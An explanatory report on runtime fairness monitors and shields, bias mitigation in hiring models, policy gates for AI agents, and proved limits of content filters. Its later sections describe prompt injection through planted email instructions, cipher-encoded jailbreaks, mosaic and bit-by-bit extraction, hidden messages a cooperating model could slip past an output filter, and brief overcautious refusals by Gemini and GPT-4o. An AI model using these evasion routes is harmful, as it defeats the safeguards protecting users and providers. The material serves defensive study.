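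Checking the interval repeatedly causes another problem. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true gap at any one check, so a monitor that recalculates it after every decision will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Henzinger and colleagues offer two kinds of monitor. One gives an interval that is reliable at any single moment, which suits an annual audit. The other gives a wider interval that is reliable across all checks at once, which suits a company that wants an alarm as soon as a gap appears. In their experiments, each update took less than a millisecond, so the delay in detecting a gap comes from waiting for enough applicants.

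A monitor also can't predict a system's future behavior without assumptions about how the system may change. It can calculate past acceptance rates exactly, but a system that has treated two groups equally for a thousand decisions might start rejecting one group tomorrow. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that no monitor can estimate the long-run average if the system may change in any way. After a company updates its model or rewrites its prompt, it should start a new count.

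### What the monitor has to know

The monitor requires data on which group each applicant belongs to. Many employers don't ask about ethnicity, some applicants decline to answer, and guessing from names introduces errors. Removing this information from the whole system wouldn't make the decisions fair. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when developers exclude protected characteristics from the inputs. A sensible arrangement is to give group membership only to the monitor, not to the model that decides.

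Measuring equal opportunity also requires knowing the outcome. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. An employer has the same problem with people it didn't hire. The monitor then has to rely on an estimate of who was qualified, and that estimate could be biased too.

The gap also doesn't show what caused it. The men in the invented example may have had more relevant experience, or the company may have advertised in places that attracted stronger male candidates. A paired test can help separate these explanations. If changing the names makes no difference, the company should look at other features of the applications.

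Such evidence also matters in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

### Overruling decisions to keep rates in range

A monitor only reports a gap, while a fairness shield changes some of the system's decisions. The shield in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) receives each person's group, the system's recommendation and a cost for overruling it, then makes the final decision. It is designed to keep the gap within a limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, at the lowest expected cost.

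One of their examples is a company in a country with two official languages. It wants the number of staff who speak each language to differ by no more than 10% of the team. It has to decide on each applicant before seeing the next, so a shield that waited until the end to intervene might be too late to correct an imbalance.

The same is true of acceptance rates. Suppose the limit is a gap of 10 points over 100 applicants. After 99, the company has accepted 20 of 50 people from group A (40%) and 14 of 49 from group B (28.6%). If the last applicant is from group B, accepting them brings the gap down to exactly 10 points. If the last applicant is from group A, even a rejection leaves a gap of 10.6. The next applicant's group isn't known in advance, so the shield has to act earlier to avoid this situation.

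It does so by working backwards. Let v be the lowest expected cost of finishing within the limit. At the end, v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that,

v(now) = Σ P(x) × min{ v(after keeping the decision), c + v(after overruling it) }

where the sum covers every kind of applicant x who might come next, P(x) is the probability of each, and c is the cost of overruling. A shield following this rule never chooses a path that might end outside the limit if a safe one exists. The calculation is fast because it depends only on the four counts, not on the order in which people applied.

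Cano and colleagues tested shields in simulations with classifiers trained on standard datasets about income, credit, criminal justice and bank marketing. Without a shield, 44% of the runs broke the limit for demographic parity and 65% broke it for equal opportunity, while none of the runs with a shield did.

Some of those violations may have been chance. If 50 people from each group apply and every applicant has a 30% chance of being accepted, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates will exceed 10 percentage points in nearly a quarter of runs. A shield would overrule decisions in those runs too. That may suit a company if a regulator checks its figures every three months, but it makes little sense if the aim is to correct a biased model.

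The effect on accuracy varied greatly. On the German credit dataset, with gender as the protected characteristic and a 10-point limit, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, while enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by more than 50 points.

Applying a shield separately to each year does not guarantee fairness over several years. Suppose that in a bad year a company accepts 10% of each group, and most applicants are from group B. In a good year it accepts 50% of each group, and most are from group A:

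| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bad year | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Good year | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Both years | 46 of 100 (46%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

There is no gap between the groups in either year, but there is a 32-point gap when the two years are combined. A shield that accounts for earlier years can correct this, though it might have to treat the groups unequally in the current year.

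### Energy shields

A shield that acts only when the limit is close switches abruptly between doing nothing and fully determining the answer. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler method, in which the probability of intervention grows with the imbalance.

Their simplest example is a website that shows each visitor an advertisement from company A or company B. Both companies have paid the same amount, so each should get about half of the views. Let x_i be 1 if visitor i gets A's advertisement and 0 if they get B's. The running average after t visitors is

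μ_t = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t) / t

The website sets two targets for this average. The running target is the range it tolerates in the short term, such as 40% to 60%. The limit target is the value or narrower range the average should approach in the long run, such as 50%.

An energy function ζ converts the current average into the probability that the shield intervenes. It is zero at a chosen pivot and rises on both sides. With a pivot of 50%, one possible function is ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)². If A has had 60% of the views so far and the system picks A again, the shield switches to B with a probability of 4%. At 70% the probability is 16%, and at 90% it is 64%. The shield never changes a decision that would reduce the imbalance.

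Because the shield acts at random, its guarantee is a probability:

P(M_t stays in the running target for every t ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

M_t is the running average after the shield's changes, and δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. With δ = 0.05, the average has at least a 95% chance of staying in range throughout. The burn-in time τ is necessary because early averages fluctuate widely. After four job applicants, for example, the acceptance rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so no shield could keep it between 60% and 70%. A similar guarantee covers the limit target.

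The designer has to choose the energy function carefully. Suppose the system picks company A 65% of the time. With the function above, the shield weakens as the average approaches 50%, so the average settles at about 61.5%, which is outside even the running target. To bring the average down to 50%, the shield must still switch 23% of A's selections when the average gets there, so the pivot has to be below 50%. In the long run, the shield changes 15% of all decisions, the difference between 65% and 50%, and a gentler method can only spread those changes out.

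For hiring or lending, M_t becomes the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, and the shield nudges that difference towards its target. Cano and colleagues compared this version with the two main types of shield from 2024 on 18 combinations of dataset, protected characteristic and classifier. The averages after 500 people were:

| Shield | Remaining gap | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
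| Energy shield | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| 2024 shield, same plan each period | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| 2024 shield, new plan each period | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The older shields' only target was a gap below 15 points, while the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The last row therefore shows the downside of a looser target, though a company might reasonably prefer that target.

The strongest guarantees assume that the designer knows how often the system accepts members of each group and that these rates don't change. If the rates are fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate them as it goes and still reach the long-run target. If they change unpredictably, no useful shield can guarantee a particular long-run value, although a steep enough energy function can keep the average within a range.

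### The person whose decision changes

To close a gap, a shield may reject a person whom the system would have accepted, perhaps a week after an almost identical applicant was accepted. An energy shield also makes the decision partly random. A rejected applicant who asked why would have to be told that the running average was too high and that a random number led to the rejection.

A shield can also violate individual fairness to achieve group fairness. Two applicants who differ only in their group may get different answers because the shield takes the group into account. Anti-discrimination law may forbid this, even when the aim is to correct an imbalance, so an employer would need legal advice before using a shield.

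Companies can reduce the harm by overruling only borderline decisions. The 2024 design allows for this, because the penalty for changing a decision can depend on how confident the system was. But in the experiments every change carried the same penalty, so the reported results don't show how well this would work.

Another option is to apply the shield to recommendations and leave the final decision to a person, but people often defer to software. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when its bias was moderate.

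Shields suit yes-or-no decisions because they can replace a decision with its opposite, but a reference letter has no opposite. If a model writes warmer letters for men than for women, a provider could score each letter for warmth and have the model rewrite some of them. The result would depend on how well the scoring works, and a rewritten letter may contain new mistakes. Free text can also be unfair in many ways at once. A model might praise men for leadership and women for kindness in equally warm letters, and a count of warm letters wouldn't show this difference.

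### Instructions, redaction and editing activations

The easiest way to reduce bias is to tell the model not to discriminate. This worked in earlier, simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it often fails when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They tried four anti-bias instructions. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for one open model, Mistral Small 24B.

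Across all the models tested, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps were also unpredictable. Asking three leading models of the time to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The low figures that Gao and colleagues found for newer models also come from short prompts, so they may not hold in a real recruitment system.

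Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. A runtime control that searches the model's reasoning for signs of prejudice would have flagged none of these explanations.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Japanese. The researchers gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The models scored the female versions an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference overall, and the measured preference for women increased slightly with Llama 3.3 70B.

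Removing the names worked much better, eliminating nearly all of the effect. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests where a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder, because the placeholder set off the model's own safety filter. A company that adds one runtime control therefore has to test it together with the others.

Removing names from résumés may not prevent racial bias if other clues to race remain. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. Editing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was the main reason, although other differences between the universities might have contributed.

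The editing method works on the model's activations. The researchers ran each model on invented cases that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that represents the characteristic. The point halfway between the groups along that direction is b. While the model is running, software replaces each activation v with

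v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. If the average is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, b is 4. The edit then sets every candidate's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The software makes this change at every layer and for every token.

On the four open models tested, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below 1. It also worked on prompts that were very different from the invented cases used to find the direction. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

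Activation editing is a runtime control, but it can reduce a biased pattern across many outputs. It applies the same change to every case, so it needs records of earlier decisions and applicants' ethnicities only for testing. As with a probe, only whoever runs the model can use it. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so a company would still need to test it on its own recruitment task.

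### Training a model to prefer less biased answers

A training-time measure can change the model's habits before anyone uses it. In *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026), the model writes four answers to the same prompt and a separate small model scores each one, with higher scores for less bias. Training then rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

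If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The best answer gets an advantage of 1.67, and the others get −1, −0.33 and −0.33. The model can learn from this comparison even if all four answers are somewhat biased, which is useful because a perfectly unbiased answer is hard to define.

Reddy and colleagues compared their method with two established methods, DPO and PPO, on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that had received no earlier training of this kind. DPO trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. PPO scores the model's own answers one at a time and uses another model to estimate how good an answer should be.

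| | Before | DPO | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of text about different groups | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Correct "can't tell" answers to ambiguous questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

The new method halved toxicity without reducing the model's score on a test of common misconceptions. The improvement on ambiguous questions is much less impressive. These questions might describe two people of different religions and ask which one did something wrong, without giving enough information to tell. Random guessing among the three options would be right about 33% of the time. Having the model write eight answers per prompt instead of four raised accuracy to 37.8%.

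On a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, all three methods worsened performance on the ambiguous questions. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few questions of this type. A method that works on one model therefore may not work on another.

These tests also don't measure unequal treatment. A model could become more polite about every group and still recommend fewer women for interview. The audit by Gao and colleagues measures decisions directly. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White-sounding names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black-sounding names in 2024, and was close to zero in 2026. This is encouraging, but the training data and the models' size probably changed too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from post-training.

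### Balancing the data

If a model has learned that engineers are men because most of the engineers in its training data were men, a developer can change the data. One common method is counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the gender reversed. A dataset with 900 sentences about male engineers and 100 about female engineers would then have 1,000 of each.

Simply swapping gendered words produces some strange text, such as a sentence about a man's pregnancy, and a model trained on it may get worse at ordinary language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large model to write more natural context around the swapped words and discards examples that are implausible according to the smaller model being trained. It reports less gender bias on standard tests without a loss of language ability. But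 *Fairness Pruning* (2026) points out that text written by a language model carries that model's biases, so the method can replace one bias with another.

Reweighting, which OpenAI used to correct DALL-E 2's training data, avoids invented text but can have side effects. In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the condition being predicted is more common. For example, a medical model might become less accurate for a minority with a high rate of the disease. But if doctors have been missing cases in that group, the recorded rate is too low and reweighting may correct the error. Equal selection rates can hide a shift in errors, so developers need to check error rates for each group.

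Augmentation is more practical during fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the developer can balance a small dataset for one task. It doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, so the developer still has to compare the model's decisions afterwards.

### When a safeguard adds bias

Filters meant to stop abuse can treat groups unequally. Toxicity classifiers learn from examples labelled by people, who may misread a dialect they don't speak. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites that work in its audit of training-data filters and runtime guardrails, and the concern applies to both.

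When a developer uses such a classifier to clean training data, the model is trained on less text in the dialect. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists this among the ways that data filtering can skew what a model learns. The model may then understand users of that dialect less well. A provider that uses the same classifier at runtime also blocks these users' harmless messages more often.

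An overall false positive rate can hide this problem, as it can for biologists. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a tenth of which are in a minority dialect. The rate could be 2.8% for speakers of the dialect and 0.8% for everyone else, a ratio of three and a half to one. A tester would need about 700 harmless messages from each group to detect this gap, according to the sample-size formula. That is far fewer than in the hiring example, but people who know the dialect have to confirm that the messages are harmless.

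Correcting bias can go wrong in a similar way. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew people of several ethnicities when asked for German soldiers from the Second World War or the founders of the United States. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The feature had also become too cautious, refusing some harmless requests.

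Google's aim of varying ethnicity was reasonable for an open request such as "a judge". But an instruction to do so changes individual pictures, and it can make a picture wrong when the request already implies who should be in it. A better control would vary the people only when the request doesn't specify a person, place or period. To test it, a developer would have to count how often each ethnic group appears in pictures from many open requests, and separately check the accuracy of pictures from specific ones.

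## What runtime controls can guarantee outright, and what they provably cannot

A fairness shield can guarantee that a rate will stay within a range because it can override any decision. A gate on an AI agent's tools has the same control over the agent's actions, and its guarantee is stronger. If deleting files isn't on the list of permitted actions, the gate blocks every deletion, even when an attacker has manipulated the model into attempting one. A filter that classifies text by its meaning can't guarantee anything similar. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about the limits of such filters, but the theorems are narrower than some accounts suggest.

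### A gate outside the model

An agent that reads email and web pages will sometimes read instructions that an attacker planted there, an attack called prompt injection. The company running the agent can write rules into the system prompt, but the model may not follow them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on such rules "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends a hard mechanism wherever the policy is definite enough for one.

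A hard mechanism is a separate program that checks each action before it happens. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a prototype called AgenticRei, which works in three steps:

1. Extract the action. Software intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to.
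2. Evaluate the policy. A rule engine compares these facts with the company's rules and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny".
3. Apply the result. The software either runs the action or blocks it and reports a policy violation to the agent.

The engine denies any action that no rule covers. It also denies an action if an error occurs, such as a crash or a timeout. The language model has no part in the decision, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

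One example is a payments agent that needs approval from the company's treasury to make a large payment. An attacker who convinces the agent that such a payment is urgent still can't get it made, because the agent has no approval to present. The prototype only simulates checking that an approval is genuine, so a real system would have to verify digital signatures.

The engine can attach a duty to a permission, such as telling the head of security after installing software. It always records the duty and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline, but it can't make the agent carry it out, because "the agent must eventually report" isn't a safety property.

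### What the guarantee depends on

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, proved what a gate of this kind guarantees. They wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The gate allows a tool call only if

(p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no error occurs

Each p is a permission that might cover the call, each r a requirement, and each f a prohibition. For example, a shop's agent might have permission to exchange orders, with the requirements that the order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed the exchange. The proof covers every possible history of actions, so no prompt can make the gate misapply its rules. The agent's safety then depends on three conditions.

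Every action with consequences has to pass through the gate. An agent that can run general commands on a computer can delete a file in many ways without calling the "delete file" tool. Sankar and colleagues therefore block tools whose effects their rules can't describe.

The facts the gate uses have to be true. If the gate relied on the agent's report that a customer had agreed, an attacker could plant a false note of that agreement. Sankar and colleagues' system instead looks up the order in the shop's database and has the customer confirm on a screen the agent doesn't control.

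The rules also have to be exact, and a list of permitted tools is rarely exact enough. An agent that may send email can send it to an attacker. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four gates on 33 attacks that would work if nothing stopped them:

| What the gate checks | Attacks it would let through |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool is on a list | 27 |
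| The tool, with simple checks on details such as the recipient | 18 |
| The tool, with thorough checks on those details | 6 |
| Whether the action fits the user's own task and keeps confidential data inside | 1 |

In a further test of the strictest gate, two small open models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the gate let 1.3% and 7.7% through. In the simulations, the attacks that got through used permitted actions with harmful content, such as a false report or an email to an allowed address with a fraudulent link in it. Stricter checks on the recipient or the file name would not have stopped these attacks.

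Even a gate that has been proved correct enforces only the rules that someone has written in a form software can check. In a customer-service test, Sankar and colleagues found that agents without a gate made at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, while agents with one made none. But those rules covered only the part of the shop's written policy that software could check. A language model acting as judge found breaches of the written policy in 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with it, though it may be wrong about some of these.

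Refusing everything would also satisfy the guarantee, so a buyer also needs to know how much useful work the gate prevents. In the customer-service test, the gate reduced task completion only slightly, from 72.7% without it to 70.9% when it blocked calls and explained why. In a second test, the researchers let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks in which the user gave the harmful instruction fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks involved changing something.

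Human approval of risky actions is no substitute for a gate. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90% of bad requests but tires as more arrive. With no gate in place, a compromised model that kept submitting requests got a severe action approved in every trial. Automatically denying requests after a fixed number limits this risk. The reviewer's behaviour is an assumption, though a plausible one.

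### Why the guarantee stops at the text

A gate can check an email's recipient because the recipient is a field with an exact value, but no field records whether the body of the email is misleading. Software can enforce an exact rule about wording, such as a ban on sending a particular account number, but the model could evade the rule by writing the number out in words. A copyright matcher can miss a lightly altered sentence for the same reason.

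An exact rule can cover text if the system may send only messages approved in advance. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, suggest templates such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", with software filling in the blanks. A company can read every template before launch and be certain that the system will send nothing else. This might suit an assistant that sorts email or reports bank balances, but not a general chatbot. If users could also send only fixed requests, a lookup table could replace the model.

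### Filtering by meaning is undecidable in general

Outside such narrow uses, a filter has to judge what a text means or what it would do. Glukhov and colleagues start with computer programs, which language models often write. They apply Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can determine correctly for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

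No filter can always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. If one could, it could also tell whether any given calculation ever finishes, because somebody could write a program that runs the calculation and deletes the files only if it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

The theorem is less damaging to filters than it sounds. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A filter can also block any program it can't analyse, as long as the provider accepts that some of those programs are harmless. The theorem only rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones, which no vendor claimed to offer. Antivirus companies have worked under the same limit for decades, and their experience suggests that the practical difficulty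 comes from malware authors who try to evade detection.

Another of their arguments applies to ordinary text of limited length. A user can ask a model to encode its answer and then decode it themselves. If a forbidden text is still forbidden in coded form, a filter that doesn't know which codes the user has would have to block everything or nothing, because every text would stand for something forbidden under some code.

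It is unreasonable to require a filter to block any text that could contain a coded message, since even a shopping list could contain one. In practice the user has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads the whole exchange may detect this. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that check inputs and outputs together, as the newer classifiers for weapons information do.

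### Permitted pieces that add up to a forbidden whole

A user can also avoid codes and ask for a forbidden text in parts. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts and write the forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the way they fit together. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary software also needs, such as one that encrypts a file. If the user requests each function in a separate conversation, a filter that sees one conversation at a time has no reason to block any of them.

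Even if a filter permits only the answers "yes" and "no", a user could extract a forbidden text by asking whether its first binary digit is 1, then its second, and so on, much as Cohen's contrived model reveals a poem. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 8,000 requests. The attack needs a model that can reliably convert text to binary and a prompt filter that doesn't block the questions.

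Account monitoring would easily catch 8,000 such requests but might well miss five ordinary-looking ones. But the user has to know S, and for many dangerous projects, knowing how the pieces fit together is most of the expertise. A mosaic of single letters would be useless, because only someone who already had the text could assemble it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers.

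### Puzzles that a fast filter cannot open

A filter has to use less computing power than the model it protects, or the provider couldn't afford to run it on every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can be a weakness. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation.

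The best-known kind works by squaring a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. After t squarings of a starting number r, the result is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. But the person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, if n = 77, which is 7 × 11, and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16. In real puzzles the primes are so large that nobody else can find them.

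Now suppose that a harmful request is locked inside a puzzle. A model with enough time can open it, but a much faster filter can't. The first theorem in the paper makes this precise. For any varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a way of writing prompts such that:

- the prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and
- no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones, provided that time-lock puzzles exist.

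The second point holds even if the filter checks for strange text, because the puzzle in the proof looks like the ordinary randomness in how people word things. A filter that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt has to pass both or block both.

Two further theorems cover a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or if the model has a public key and only it holds the matching secret key, even a filter more powerful than the model can't detect the harmful prompts. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone could plant a key in the web pages a model learns from. Preventing that requires control over the training data.

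### Output filters and hidden harm

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it also sees the answer, but the fourth theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that there is still a limit to what it can detect. For every model, there exist a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

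The proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model. The second model hides a message in innocent-looking text, and the output counts as harmful because of that message, which neither the filter nor the model's ordinary readers would see. Uncovering the message takes far more computation than the filter has.

Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a nude picture or a page copied from a novel. It applies more to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

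Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, make this the centre of their reply. They observe that the model and the standard of harm share a covert channel that the filter can't read, and that the theorem relies on a judgement of harm that is out of the filter's reach from the start. They also prove that if one component produces useful answers and another reliably recognises harmful ones, a system that releases only the answers the second component accepts is both useful and safe, within the limits proved for each component. This justifies building the filter as a separate component but doesn't show how to make it reliable, and they concede that a reliable filter may have to be about as complex as the model.

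### How far the theorems reach

The theorems establish only that some models defeat all filters of a certain kind. They don't rule out a filter that works on a particular provider's model, which is all that provider needs. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results by presenting them as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology.

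The revised *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) answers that an outside body may have to impose a filter on models it can't inspect, so the filter must work for all of them. This is a good argument against relying on a regulator's universal filter, or on one that a company buys for somebody else's model. It is much less persuasive against relying on a filter when the provider trained the model and can test the two together.

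The models in the proofs are also contrived. The one in the first theorem searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, spends a long time solving it and then follows whatever instructions it finds. No developer would build such a model on purpose. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed theoretical.

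Cruder versions of the idea work on real systems. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers led by Jaiden Fairoze got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by disguising requests with a simple cipher. In the revised paper, Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small open filters. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the prompts in plain language and between 66% and 88% when they were encoded, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma already missed 79% in plain language, which left little room for encoding to increase the rate.

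These experiments support the warning that a prompt filter is weak if the model can interpret inputs that the filter can't. They don't test the theorems, because a filter could learn to recognise simple ciphers or refuse all coded text. The models also answered in ordinary language, so a good output filter could still have caught their answers.

Ball and colleagues' theorems don't imply their concluding call to spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Their result on outputs holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, so matching the model's resources would not be enough in the worst case, and it may not be necessary with an ordinary model.

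Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a minimum level of harm that no filter can remove. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, they put several kinds of filter around existing models and gave each filter more and more attempts to find a safe answer. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful answers largely by keywords, so harmless answers that mention a suspicious word would keep the measured rate above zero however good the filter was.

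The theorems by Ball and colleagues also depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. The attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* concern a signature scheme and a shortened version of a common cipher, neither of which is a time-lock puzzle. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether puzzles based on repeated squaring are affected. The first theorem needs only one secure kind of puzzle, and cryptographers have built others from lattice problems. Several of the new post-quantum standards also use lattice problems, and the two companies report that their findings don't affect those standards. If every known kind of puzzle failed, existing filters would catch no more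 jailbreaks than they do now, but the first and fourth theorems, which rely on puzzles, would lose their support. The two theorems about secret and public keys would not, because they rest on other, weaker assumptions.

For a provider, the theorems' most important assumption is that the filter has access only to text. They don't cover linear probes, which read the model's activations. If a model decodes a hidden request to answer it, the activations may well contain traces of the decoded request that a probe could find.

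*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about testing models. Access to the internals removes the barrier, and the difficulty becomes the accuracy of the probe, which the paper measures as

γ = specificity + sensitivity − 1

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so γ is recall minus the false positive rate. A probe that catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a γ of 0.89, while one that flags at random has a γ of 0. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that access to a model's internals can reveal differences that don't show in its behaviour, but doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees. Even a probe that the impossibility theorems don't cover can miss attacks, and only testing can show how many.

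## How to turn test results into a claim about a safeguard

A test shows how often a safeguard failed against particular attackers in a particular period. A buyer or regulator wants to know how often it will fail against other attackers later, and how much damage they could do. Part of this can be estimated statistically, but the rest depends on judgements about who the attackers are, how persistent they are and how quickly the provider reacts.

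### What 13 failures and 2 failures can show

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside attackers to get weapons information past four successive designs of Anthropic's classifiers, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each attacker had eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

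Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier that replaced it. The rates are 0.0187 and 0.0088 per thousand queries, so the newer design failed less than half as often. The team concluded that the newer design was substantially more robust.

Such small counts can differ by luck alone. If a test of a given size produces λ failures on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k:

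P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The exact 95% interval contains every value of λ that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 13 failures it runs from 6.92, where 13 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 22.23, where 13 or fewer would. For 2 failures it runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing by the number of queries in thousands gives these intervals for the rates:

| Design | Failures | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
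|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the first two designs overlap almost completely, so the exchange classifier might be many times better than the older design or no better.

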